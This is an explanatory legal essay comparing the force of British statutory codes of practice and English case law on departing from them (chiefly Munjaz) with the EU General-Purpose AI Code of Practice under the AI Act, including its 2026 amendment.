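# How much force semi-binding codes of practice have on AI developers

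## What a code of practice is and how a statute gives it weight

A code of practice is a document that sets out how people should carry out an activity, such as driving, running a factory or dismissing an employee. Codes tend to be longer and plainer than statutes, and much of their content is advice. Some are private codes, which a profession or trade association writes for its members. Others are statutory codes, which a minister or regulator issues under a power in an Act. The Act usually sets how much weight the code has in a dispute.

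The most familiar statutory code in Britain is the Highway Code, the government's rules for road users. Rules that restate offences use the words MUST or MUST NOT. The others use softer words such as "should", and ignoring them is not in itself an offence. Suppose a driver follows the car in front too closely, against the Code's advice, and hits it when it brakes. The injured person can sue for negligence, but must show that the driver fell short of the ordinary care and skill of an average motorist. That standard is vague, and the Code supplies the detail. According to LexisNexis' *Road traffic accidents*, a guide for practising lawyers, a court begins by considering how the Code applies. The claimant can rely on a breach of it as tending to establish liability, so the driver may owe damages largely because of a rule that carries no penalty.

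A code that works like this is semi-binding. Breaching it is not itself an offence or a civil wrong, but a court or regulator takes it into account when deciding whether somebody met a binding duty. The code is therefore only advice unless it relates to such a duty, such as the driver's duty to take care on the road.

The European Union has a semi-binding code for AI developers, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the AI code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The EU AI Act, the Union's main statute on AI, places duties on the provider of such a model, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls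 systemic risk, meaning risk on a large scale. The AI code describes how providers can meet their duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers whether or not they sign.

### Five clauses, from weakest to strongest

A code's force depends heavily on the clause that ties it to the duty. British statutes show the range of these clauses well, because Parliament has attached codes to duties since the 1930s without ever settling on one formula. The five clauses below are all in force, and they differ most in who has to prove what.

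The mildest way a statute gives a code weight is by imposing a duty to "have regard" to it. The Mental Health Act 1983 obliges the Secretary of State to prepare a code for the doctors, hospital managers and other professionals who admit and treat psychiatric patients. Under section 118(2D), those people "shall have regard to the code" when they perform functions under the Act. The section does not make the code evidence of anything, and it sets no consequence for departing from it. A patient who objects must show that the hospital failed to consider the code or dealt with it in some other unlawful way. Read literally, the section allows a hospital to depart from the code after considering it, but the English courts have also expected public hospitals to have cogent reasons for doing so.

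Parliament added the subsection with effect from 3 November 2008. Mental Health Law Online's *Legal status of Code of Practice set out in Act* says the aim was to put into statute a position that the House of Lords had explained in 2005. Before that, the best statement of the code's status was in the code itself. Foster's *One Code to rule them all, one code to bind them* quotes the 1999 edition, which accepted that there was no legal duty to comply but warned that a failure to follow the code "could be referred to in evidence in legal proceedings". The Mental Health Act 2025 provides for new principles to guide decisions under the 1983 Act, but that change still had no commencement date in early 2026, according to Mental Health Law Online's *MHA 2025 information update*.

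Section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 goes further and makes a breach of the Highway Code usable as evidence. A person's failure to observe the Code "shall not of itself render that person liable to criminal proceedings", but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on it "as tending to establish or negative any liability which is in question". Because the breach only tends to establish liability, the burden of proof does not change. In the crash described above, the injured person must still prove that the driver was too close, that this was careless, and that the carelessness caused the injury. The driver does not have to prove anything, but would be sensible to offer an explanation.

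The word "negative" applies to the opposite situation. If a pedestrian steps into the road in breach of the Code and then sues, the motorist can point to the pedestrian's failure to defeat the claim. The subsection covers only failures, so a driver who kept to every rule can still say so in court but cannot rely on the statute to do it.

Employment law gives courts less freedom to ignore a code. Acas, the state conciliation service, issues codes on relations at work, including how to handle disciplinary disputes. Under section 207 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, these codes are admissible before an employment tribunal, which must take into account any provision it considers relevant. Section 207A applies when an employee wins a claim on a matter covered by a code on resolving disputes and the employer unreasonably failed to comply with that code. The tribunal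 may then raise the award by up to 25% if it thinks that "just and equitable in all the circumstances". It may likewise reduce the award by up to 25% if the employee unreasonably failed to comply, so an award of £20,000 could become anything from £15,000 to £25,000.

A tribunal can adjust an award only if the underlying claim succeeds, so an employee who cannot prove unfair dismissal, for example, gets nothing for the employer's breach of the code. The failure to follow the code must also be unreasonable. Section 207A does not assign the burden of showing that it was, and requires only that this "appears to the employment tribunal", so in practice the side that wants the adjustment has to argue for it.

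With section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 the burden of proof itself moves. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator for workplaces, approves codes that give practical guidance on the Act and on regulations under it. Failure to observe an approved code does not of itself make anyone liable, in civil or in criminal proceedings. In a prosecution for breach of the requirement that the code explains, though, the prosecutor can take a short cut:

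1. The prosecutor identifies a provision of a code that was in force for that requirement at the time, and that the court considers relevant to something the prosecution has to prove.
2. The prosecutor proves that the defendant failed to observe the provision.
3. The court must then treat that matter "as proved unless the court is satisfied" that the defendant complied with the requirement in some other way.

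A regulation might require adequate guards on a machine, and an approved code might recommend a guard that cuts the power when someone opens it. If the prosecutor shows that the machine had no such guard, the court must treat the guarding as inadequate unless the employer satisfies it that a different device was adequate. Without the code, the prosecutor would have to call evidence on what adequate guarding meant.

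The rule in section 17 applies only in criminal cases, so an injured worker who sues for damages cannot use it. It also treats only the particular matter as proved, and the prosecutor must still establish the rest of the offence. An employer who followed the code has a good argument, but the section does not guarantee acquittal.

Part 3 of the Online Safety Act 2023 offers such a guarantee. The Act requires social media services, search engines and similar businesses to deal with illegal content and protect children, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes that recommend measures for each duty. Under section 49(1), a company "is to be treated as complying with a relevant duty" if it takes the recommended measures that apply to it. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* likens this to a "safe harbour". The company has to show that it took the measures. Once it has,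 Ofcom cannot argue that the company breached that duty because the measures failed in its particular case, since the subsection makes no exception for such failures. The protection does not cover the separate duty to assess risks, so a company that adopts every measure in the codes must still carry out its own risk assessments.

A company may also take measures other than those in the code. Under section 50, failing to follow a code does not of itself expose the company to legal proceedings, and nothing in the Act presumes that the company has broken its duty. Ofcom has to establish a breach on the facts. Both Ofcom and the courts must take the relevant parts of the code into account. Ofcom must also consider whether the alternative measures apply to every area of the service that the duty covers and, where appropriate, protect free expression and privacy.

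The paperwork makes departing from a code burdensome. Section 23 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires a social media company to keep a written record of the code measures it uses and of any alternatives, and section 34 requires the same of search engines. Ofcom's *Record keeping and review guidance* explains that the record must describe the alternative measure and how it fulfils the duty. Ofcom still bears the formal burden of proof, but the company must write down its defence before anyone alleges a breach.

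Whether section 49 is stronger than section 17 of the health and safety Act depends on whether the company intends to follow the code. No provision on the list benefits a company that follows its code more than section 49. Section 17 is much harsher on a company that departs from the code, because a prosecutor who proves the departure no longer has to prove the point at issue. A legislature can reward following a code without attaching a disadvantage to ignoring it, or the reverse, so any estimate of the AI code's force has to consider both.

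### "Quasi-legislation" and the argument about it

The Highway Code goes back to the Road Traffic Act 1930, but lawyers took some time to name rules of this type. In 1944 Robert Megarry, an English barrister who later became a judge, used the term "quasi-legislation" in an article on the announcements by which government departments told the public how they would apply the law. Wartime government had already made lawyers uneasy about who was writing the rules. In April of that year, *The 10,000 Commandments* (Allen, 1944) questioned the practice of "skeleton" legislation, in which Parliament set the broad lines and left ministers to supply the detail by order. Unlike codes and circulars, those orders were law.

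By the time Gabriele Ganz published *Quasi-Legislation* in 1987, codes had spread to factories, trade unions, police stations and hospitals. She grouped them with circulars and other guidance because nobody could enforce any of them directly in civil or criminal proceedings. Robert Baldwin, another legal scholar, later preferred the term "tertiary legislation", to distinguish such rules from Acts and from the regulations that ministers make under them. According to the summary of his account in Times Higher Education's *Building regulations for halfway houses*, these rules create no rights that a court will enforce, but they can have indirect legal effects.

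In January 1988 Lord Elwyn-Jones complained in the House of Lords that codes of practice were "somewhat indeterminate bits of the law" and that the position was unsatisfactory for both Parliament and the citizen, according to Hansard, the official record of debates (Hansard 1988). Two years earlier another peer had objected that judges treated codes as standards of good practice and not as principles of law (Hansard 1986). On that approach, if a tribunal mishandled a code, the losing side would have no remedy unless the decision was perverse. The government responded in January 1988 by giving departments and parliamentary draftsmen a guidance note on the content and legal effect of statutory codes (Hansard 1988).

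The main arguments for codes are speed and expertise. In 1982 the government proposed a simpler procedure for revising the Highway Code, which the minister defended as a way to keep the Code up to date and avoid the long gaps between earlier editions (Hansard, 1982). The present Act similarly lets the minister make alterations that merely follow from a change in the statute book without laying them before Parliament. Hickie (2012), in *Diminishing the efficacy of disallowance motions*, adds some less obvious advantages from Australia: several jurisdictions can harmonise their rules by referring to one shared code, and a legislature can use a code to spell out what due diligence means, so that businesses don't have to work it out from court judgments.

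Critics reply that codes make law without a vote. In 1984 a Conservative MP, Tony Marlow, called it "appalling" that unelected bodies could put forward codes that the House of Commons could not amend (Hansard, 1984). Hickie, a former legislation adviser, describes a similar loss of control in New South Wales, where parliament could veto a regulation but not a code, so whether members had any say depended on what a document was called. Regulations that referred to a code often did so in a single clause, so a member who disliked one provision of the code could only strike out the whole reference, along with the provisions that were useful.

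Later changes to a code are even harder to control. Hickie cites federal airport regulations of 1997 that relied on test methods the United States Environmental Protection Agency issued "from time to time", so a foreign agency could change Australian rules without a vote in Australia. A Senate committee found that the regulations exceeded the minister's power. Hickie proposes tying each reference to a dated version of the code, so that any revision needs a new regulation. This restores the vote but loses some of the speed that made a code attractive.

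The British statutes show that the objection applies more to some codes than to others. Either House can block changes to the Highway Code within 40 days, and the mental health code and Ofcom's online safety codes are open to a similar veto. Some Acas codes need a positive vote in both Houses. Members can stop any of these codes but cannot rewrite them, so Marlow's complaint still holds. For approved codes on health and safety, the Executive must consult and obtain the Secretary of State's consent, but section 16 of the 1974 Act does not require anyone to put the code before Parliament, even though a breach of it can contribute substantially to a criminal conviction.

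## What the EU AI Act and the Commission say the AI code is worth

Thirteen independent experts developed the AI code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rightsholders and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). No parliament voted on it, and its legal weight comes from the AI Act. Articles 53 and 55 set out what providers must do and how they can use a code to show that they have done it. Article 56 governs how codes are drawn up and who assesses them, and Article 101 makes them relevant to fines. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets these articles, and an amendment in July 2026 rewrote part of Article 56.

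### The duties and the three chapters

Article 53(1) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build the models into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The first two duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public parameters, unless they have systemic risk. Article 55(1) also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, partly by trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

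Some of these duties are vague. Cybersecurity must be "adequate", for instance, and evaluations must reflect "the state of the art". The AI code supplies the detail. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models.

The Transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. In the Copyright chapter, signatories promise, among other things, to respect machine-readable instructions that keep web crawlers off a site. In the much longer Safety and Security chapter, they agree to write a framework for managing systemic risk, assess their models under it, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation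 of people.

A signatory can adhere to the code without following every technical detail. It may replace a security measure on the code's list with another that achieves the same objective. The drafters also wrote in a recital to the Safety and Security chapter that more efficient methods deserve recognition if a provider can show that they are at least as safe.

The code does not cover the public summary of training content. Providers must write that summary on a template from the AI Office, whether or not they sign the code. For the duties the code does cover, all three chapters state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

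### Evidence of compliance, but no presumption

Under Article 53(4), a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from a European standards body and cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that complies with one has a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission must accept that it has met the duties the standard covers until the contrary is shown. Article 55(2) applies the same scheme to the extra duties on systemic risk, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

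The AI Act attaches a presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards, in the sentence directly after the one on codes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also reserve the presumption for harmonised standards and call a code "a temporary tool" (paragraph 100).

Those guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the legislature has since taken the Commission's view, writing in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, that codes have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not create rules, but a provider that claimed a presumption for the AI code would now contradict the article's wording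 and the stated views of the Commission and the legislature.

Suppose a provider tests a model as the code recommends, and the AI Office later suspects that the tests were too shallow. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Office would have to presume the tests were sufficient unless it could show otherwise. Because it followed the code instead, the provider can only offer its adherence as evidence, which the Office may find unconvincing.

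The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently, whichever document the provider followed. If the Commission had declared a code adequate, it would struggle to call a provider negligent for following it. That argument depends on the facts, though, and would be weak if the provider knew the recommended tests were missing something.

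The code's role ends when a harmonised standard on the same duties appears. Many months after the code came out, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, so this is not imminent. According to the guidelines, if the Commission does request a standard and the result is late or unsatisfactory, it may adopt "common specifications" by implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers in a statute.

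### Explaining a departure

Under Article 53(4), providers that neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Providers can therefore lawfully depart from a code, but they have to explain the departure, and the Commission decides whether the explanation is good enough.

This duty depends on whether a provider adheres to the code, and signing does not prove that it does. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing only as a signal of intent to adhere. Under the wording of Article 53(4), a company that signs the code and then ignores it is in the same position as one that never signed. The Act does not specify how much of the code a signatory may neglect before it stops adhering. The guidelines settle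 only the case of a provider that opts out of a whole chapter. That provider loses the benefit of the code "in that respect", so a company that rejected the Copyright chapter could still rely on the Transparency chapter.

Section 5.1 of the guidelines explains what the European Commission wants from providers that do not adhere:

- They "will have to report" the measures they have taken to the AI Office.
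- The Commission expects them to explain how those measures ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis".
- They may receive more requests for information, and for access to the model so that the Office can evaluate it, because the Office will know less about how they comply.

A gap analysis compares a provider's practices with each measure in the code. If the code calls for outside evaluators and the provider uses its own staff, the provider would record the difference and argue that internal testing is adequate. The AI Act does not mention gap analyses, and the Commission offers one only as an example, so a provider could explain itself in some other form. A provider that does write one has to use the code as a benchmark, even though it never agreed to follow it.

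The additional requests create new ways for a provider to break the law. It risks a fine under Article 101 if it fails to comply with a formal request for information, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation, even if its model satisfies every other requirement.

Providers that adhere to the code can better predict how the Commission will regulate them, because it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. The Commission also says that they will benefit from "increased trust". Adhering also gives the AI Office a detailed list of commitments to check. For the largest developers, adhering may make only a modest difference to paperwork, since the Commission expects proactive reporting from all providers of models with systemic risk, whether they comply through the code or by other means.

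In its answers to common questions, the European Commission also said that for the first year it would regard signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the power to fine took effect. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. EU case law on non-binding instruments determines how far a provider could hold the Commission to any of these assurances.

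### What adherence is worth when the Commission sets a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of EUR 40 billion could therefore be fined up to EUR 1.2 billion. The EUR 15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that a provider breached the Act itself or failed to cooperate with its requests, because departing from a code is not a ground for a fine.

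Below the cap, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take into account commitments "made in relevant codes of practice", but the article does not specify how much they should reduce a fine, so a company cannot work out from the Act in advance what adherence would save it. Under the Acas rule, an employment tribunal can adjust an award by no more than 25%, which on a fine of EUR 1.2 billion would be EUR 300 million. The Commission could take commitments into account and reduce a provider's fine by less than that, or by more.

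The guidelines are narrower than Article 101. The article requires the Commission to take account of commitments "made" in a code, but in paragraph 96 of the guidelines the Commission says it "may" treat commitments "implemented" in line with a code as a mitigating factor. Under the guidelines, a company that signed the code but did little to implement it would get no credit.

The article also does not specify whether a commitment can count against a provider. The Commission might argue that breaking a commitment makes an infringement worse, because the company had acknowledged in writing what it ought to do. A signatory could reply that it had no warning, since the guidelines mention only mitigation. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, because it can cancel, reduce or increase any fine under Article 101.

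### What changed in July 2026

The regulation that amended the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the power to fine did. It replaced Article 56(6), the paragraph on how the EU institutions assess codes. The table compares the original Article 56 with the new version.

| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
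| Who publishes the assessment of adequacy | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission |
| Power to approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU | The Commission, by implementing act | None in this paragraph |

Replacing the AI Office with the Commission changes little, because Article 3(47) already treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The bigger change is to the role of the AI Board, which represents the member states. It used to assess codes alongside the AI Office, but now it gives an opinion that the Commission must take very seriously but need not follow.

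The legislature never defined "general validity". It could have meant that an approved code became the only way for anyone, signatory or not, to demonstrate compliance or, more modestly, that the code had the same standing throughout the Union without becoming compulsory. The Commission can no longer use the power to grant general validity to extend the AI code to companies that refuse to sign it. Paragraph 99 of the guidelines and recital 117 of the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, still mention the power, but neither can restore it.

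The AI code did not need general validity to have legal effect. Its standing rests on assessments that the Commission and the Board published on 1 August 2025, which found it adequate. According to recital 41 of the amendment, codes have such limited effect that approval by implementing act is "not strictly necessary".

The amended Act still refers to an "approved" code in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), although Article 56(6) no longer provides for approval. A provider might argue that no approved code exists, so even signatories must demonstrate alternative means of compliance. The European Parliament and Council answered this in recital 41, writing that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The recital cites Article 54(2), apparently in error for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU. The word "approved"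 serves a purpose only if it is read as "assessed as adequate".

The Commission can also impose binding rules under Article 56(9), which the amendment did not change. It may adopt "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office "deems it is not adequate" after an assessment under Article 56(6). The first condition was not met.

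It is less clear whether the Commission could now change its mind about the AI code and use this power. The deadline comes at the start of the sentence, so a provider could argue that it covers both an unfinished code and an inadequate one, and that the power has lapsed. The better reading is that the deadline applies only to finishing a code. The finding of inadequacy has its own "if", and Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep evaluating codes regularly, which would be less useful if it could not act on a code that had become outdated. On that reading, the Commission cannot make the AI code itself compulsory, but it could declare the code inadequate and replace it with rules that bind every provider. It would need the support of a committee of member states. Developers who dislike the code therefore have some reason to keep it working, since stricter rules could replace it if it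 failed.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The AI Act provides for codes on one other subject, the transparency of AI-generated content. Under Article 50, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The Commission published a code on these duties on 10 June 2026. It calls for signatories that provide such systems to combine digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

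The July amendment also rewrote Article 50(7), which governs the marking code. Under it, the Commission must assess whether adherence to the code is "adequate to ensure compliance". This is a more demanding test than the one in Article 56(6), under which the Commission assesses whether the text of the AI code covers the relevant duties. If the Commission finds the marking code inadequate, it may adopt common rules, and Article 50(7) contains no date that casts doubt on that power.

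In another respect, the Act gives the marking code much less support. Article 50 has no equivalent of Article 53(4), so it doesn't entitle providers to rely on a code or require others to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. Yet the Commission describes the consequences of not signing in almost the same terms. According to its *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), companies that do not sign must be prepared to demonstrate compliance by other means, may have to carry out a gap analysis, and may face more requests for information. The law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* adds that authorities may treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set fines.

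The Commission accepts on the same page that not signing does not breach the Act, and that any enforcement would concern Article 50 itself. It attaches similar burdens to both codes even though the statutory wording behind them is very different, which suggests that much of a code's practical force comes from how the regulator chooses to supervise. The wording would matter more in a dispute. A company that refused to produce a gap analysis on watermarks could argue that nothing in Article 50 requires one, while a provider that refused to explain its safety measures at all would have to argue that Article 53(4) did not require it to.

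National authorities generally supervise the marking duties. Since the amendment, however, the AI Office alone has had authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A developer that makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it will therefore usually answer to the AI Office under both codes.

### Where the AI code fits among the five British clauses

The AI code gives a provider that follows it more legal protection than the Highway Code gives a careful driver. The Road Traffic Act gives no credit for keeping to the Highway Code, whereas Article 53(4) of the AI Act expressly lets a provider use its adherence as evidence of compliance. This protection is still much weaker than the safe harbour in section 49 of the Online Safety Act, because the Commission can accept that a provider did everything in the AI code and still find a breach.

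An AI provider that departs from the code must do more to account for its alternatives than an online company that departs from an Ofcom code. The provider has to demonstrate to the Commission that its means are adequate, whereas the online company mainly has to keep a record. Section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work Act is harsher than either because it shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a departure is proved, which the AI Act does not do.

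How closely Article 53(4) resembles section 17 depends on what happens when a provider's explanation fails. Suppose a company ignores the code's advice on cybersecurity and cannot persuade the Commission that its own protections are adequate. The Commission could fine it for breaching the duty to demonstrate adequate means, because Article 101 covers any "relevant" provision of the Act. The Commission could also try to infer from this that the company's cybersecurity was inadequate. If the Court of Justice accepted that inference without further proof, departing from the AI code would carry nearly the same risk as departing from an approved safety code. If the Court required the Commission to prove the weakness independently, the company's position would be much closer to that of a company under the Online Safety Act.

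## English rulings on public bodies that departed from a code

English courts have worked out in some detail what a public body must show when it decides not to follow a code. The leading case is *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. It concerned the mental health code's guidance on how often a doctor should check on a patient whom staff had confined to a room. At the time, the Mental Health Act did not expressly require hospitals even to have regard to the code.

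### Ashworth Hospital's seclusion policy

Staff at Ashworth, one of three high-security psychiatric hospitals in England, secluded a patient named Colonel Munjaz four times in 2001 and 2002, for between four and 18 days each time. Seclusion means confining a patient under supervision in a room, which staff may lock, to protect other people. Munjaz still spent some time with staff or other patients on all but one of those days.

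Under the 1999 edition of the code, two nurses should review the need for seclusion every two hours and a doctor every four hours. Ashworth kept the nurses' reviews but made the doctors' reviews less frequent, first in a 1999 policy and then in one that took effect in December 2002. The table shows how many medical reviews a patient would receive after the first day.

| Time in seclusion | The code | Ashworth's 1999 policy | Ashworth's 2002 policy |
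|---|---|---|---|
| Days 2 and 3 | 6 a day | 2 a day | 2 a day |
| Days 4 to 7 | 6 a day | 1 a day | 2 a day |
| From day 8 | 6 a day | 1 a day | 3 a week |

Munjaz challenged both policies by judicial review, a procedure in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. In 2000 the High Court struck down the first policy, holding that Ashworth's high security did not justify so few reviews. The second policy survived, although it provided for more reviews in the first week and far fewer afterwards. From day 8 to day 14, a patient would have 42 medical reviews under the code but three at Ashworth, where a patient could go 72 hours without one.

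By the time the case reached the House of Lords, Munjaz no longer complained about his own treatment. His expert witness thought fewer reviews made seclusion riskier, but she found no evidence that this had harmed him or that more reviews would have shortened his seclusion. The judges therefore had to decide only whether Ashworth was entitled to have such a policy.

### The Court of Appeal's rule and Lord Bingham's test

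The High Court upheld Ashworth Hospital's new policy in 2002, treating the code as guidance that the hospital only had to take into account. Harding writes in *Judicial recognition of the status of the Code of Practice* that, on this view, a departure was unlawful only if no reasonable hospital would have made it. Harding was a barrister at Mind, a mental health charity that intervened in the case on Munjaz's side.

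In 2003 the Court of Appeal took a much stricter view. Improper seclusion can breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits degrading treatment and protects private life, and the court reasoned that the code needed enough weight to guard against this. A hospital could depart from the code for a good reason that concerned an individual patient, or a group of patients who shared well-defined characteristics, but not "as a matter of policy" by drawing an arbitrary line, as Ashworth had done after day seven.

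The House of Lords reversed that decision by three votes to two. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, wrote at paragraph 21 that the code was guidance and not instruction, but "much more than mere advice". A hospital had to consider it with great care and could depart from it "only if it has cogent reasons for doing so". A court should examine those reasons "with the intensity which the importance and sensitivity of the subject matter requires". Lord Hope agreed and added that the hospital must spell out its reasons clearly, logically and convincingly.

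The House of Lords' test was more lenient towards Ashworth than the Court of Appeal's, although "cogent reasons" sounds stricter than "good reason" and Lord Hope said that he was going further than the Court of Appeal. Lord Brown, one of the dissenters, explained that experts may reasonably disagree about the best policy, with the code reflecting one view and a hospital preferring another. The Court of Appeal would have made the hospital follow the code, while the majority in the House of Lords let it keep its own policy if it could defend it. Lord Hope also doubted that the Court of Appeal's distinction between groups and policies made sense, because a hospital that departed from the code case by case, with no written rules, would be more likely to act arbitrarily than one with a published policy.

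At paragraph 23 Lord Bingham accepted three reasons for Ashworth's departure:

1. The code was for mental hospitals in general and did not address the special problems of high-security ones.
2. It made no special provision for patients who needed seclusion for more than a few days. In Ashworth's experience their condition changed slowly, and it was unsafe to rely on an apparent improvement until it had lasted for some time.
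3. Parliament had left the final decision to the people responsible for detaining and treating patients.

The first two reasons, which were specific to Ashworth and its patients, provided most of the justification for its departure from the code. The point about Parliament helps explain why the law permits departures, but it could hardly justify a particular one, because any hospital could make it.

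Ashworth also had good evidence that it had thought about the code. Its policy reproduced important parts of the code, referred to others, and explained in the introduction why a high-security hospital needed something different. Four doctors and the hospital's two most senior nursing managers gave witness statements. Munjaz, Mind and the Mental Health Act Commission, the official watchdog, strongly disputed this evidence, and Lord Bingham acknowledged that many eminent experts disagreed with Ashworth. He did not think the court should settle a professional debate. A court could not condemn a hospital's practice as unlawful if the hospital supported it with cogent reasons.

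Finally, Ashworth had other safeguards to compensate for the missing medical reviews. Nurses still recorded their observations every 15 minutes. From day eight, a manager from another ward reviewed the case daily and a team from several professions did so weekly. A group chaired by the medical director monitored all seclusion in the hospital, and Ashworth had to notify the Mental Health Act Commission when seclusion lasted more than seven days. Lord Bingham relied on these safeguards mainly to show that the policy was compatible with human rights, but Lord Hope also cited them as evidence that Ashworth had taken care in departing from the code.

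### The dissents and the Strasbourg judgment

Lord Steyn would have kept the Court of Appeal's rule. He thought it unlikely that Parliament had authorised a system in which hospitals could depart from the code as a matter of policy, since patients' protection would then depend on where they were detained. He also quoted Munjaz's lawyers, who asked why Ashworth could not hold one review a month if it could cut 42 reviews to three.

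Lord Brown dissented on a narrower ground. He agreed that the Mental Health Act, read in the ordinary way, allowed Ashworth to adopt its own policy. But Article 8 of the Convention permits interference with private life only "in accordance with the law", and he thought a hospital policy that managers could easily change was too insubstantial to meet that requirement. He was also troubled by how much practice varied: Ashworth had secluded one patient for most of nine years, but after the patient moved to Rampton, another high-security hospital, no seclusion lasted as long as eight hours. Lord Scott, who sided with the majority, replied that Ashworth had a legal duty to protect its other patients, and that secluding a dangerous patient for that purpose was in accordance with the law.

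Four of the five judges therefore accepted that, human rights aside, a hospital could depart from the code as a matter of policy. Munjaz took the human rights argument to the European Court of Human Rights, which unanimously rejected it in *Case of Munjaz v. The United Kingdom* (2012). The court held that the majority in the House of Lords had "struck the right balance" between protecting vulnerable patients and deferring to clinicians. It declined to decide whether the code should have been binding, and asked instead whether Ashworth's own policy gave patients enough protection against arbitrary treatment. It found that the policy did, giving some weight to the procedural safeguards Ashworth had retained from the code and to the outside scrutiny of long periods of seclusion.

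Lord Steyn had warned that other hospitals would be free to reject the code too. Lord Hope answered that only Ashworth had replaced the code's rules on seclusion with its own policy, and the European Court of Human Rights saw no evidence that the ruling had encouraged others to do so. But the court also noted that the Mental Health Act Commission's report for 2001–2003 had found many hospitals failing to comply with those rules. If only Ashworth had adopted a different policy, the others were presumably falling short without announcing it or giving reasons. The cogent-reasons test does little to restrain a hospital that quietly ignores a code unless somebody finds out and goes to court.

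### Departures that failed, and a weaker duty

The Court of Appeal heard Munjaz's case together with that of S, a patient whom Airedale NHS Trust had secluded in July 2002 because he was threatening staff and it had no secure bed for him. He remained in seclusion, toward the end only at night, until he moved to a secure unit on 2 August. Harding reports that the court held his seclusion became unlawful once it was no longer necessary and proportionate within the meaning of the code. Airedale did not appeal, according to Foster, so the House of Lords never considered whether a shortage of beds could be a cogent reason. Ashworth had argued that its patients were different, whereas Airedale's problem was a lack of resources, which many hospitals could claim.

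In 2012 the London borough of Newham lost a case about tactile paving, the textured surface that helps visually impaired people find their way. It had adopted a lower specification than the one in national guidance. No statute gave the guidance any particular weight, but the judge still required cogent reasons for departing from it, and Newham's were not good enough, according to the Legal Action Group's digest of the case, *R (Mohammed Mohsan Ali) v Newham LBC*. The guidance rested on expert analysis and used imperative language, and people who cannot see well need paving to mean the same thing everywhere.

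Tower Hamlets, another London borough, lost a case over its policy on fees, which treated foster carers who were related to the child differently from those who were not, contrary to statutory guidance. The High Court judge held that the council had to show cogent reasons for departing from the guidance and had not, because there was no evidence that it had considered other possibilities, Local Government Lawyer reported.

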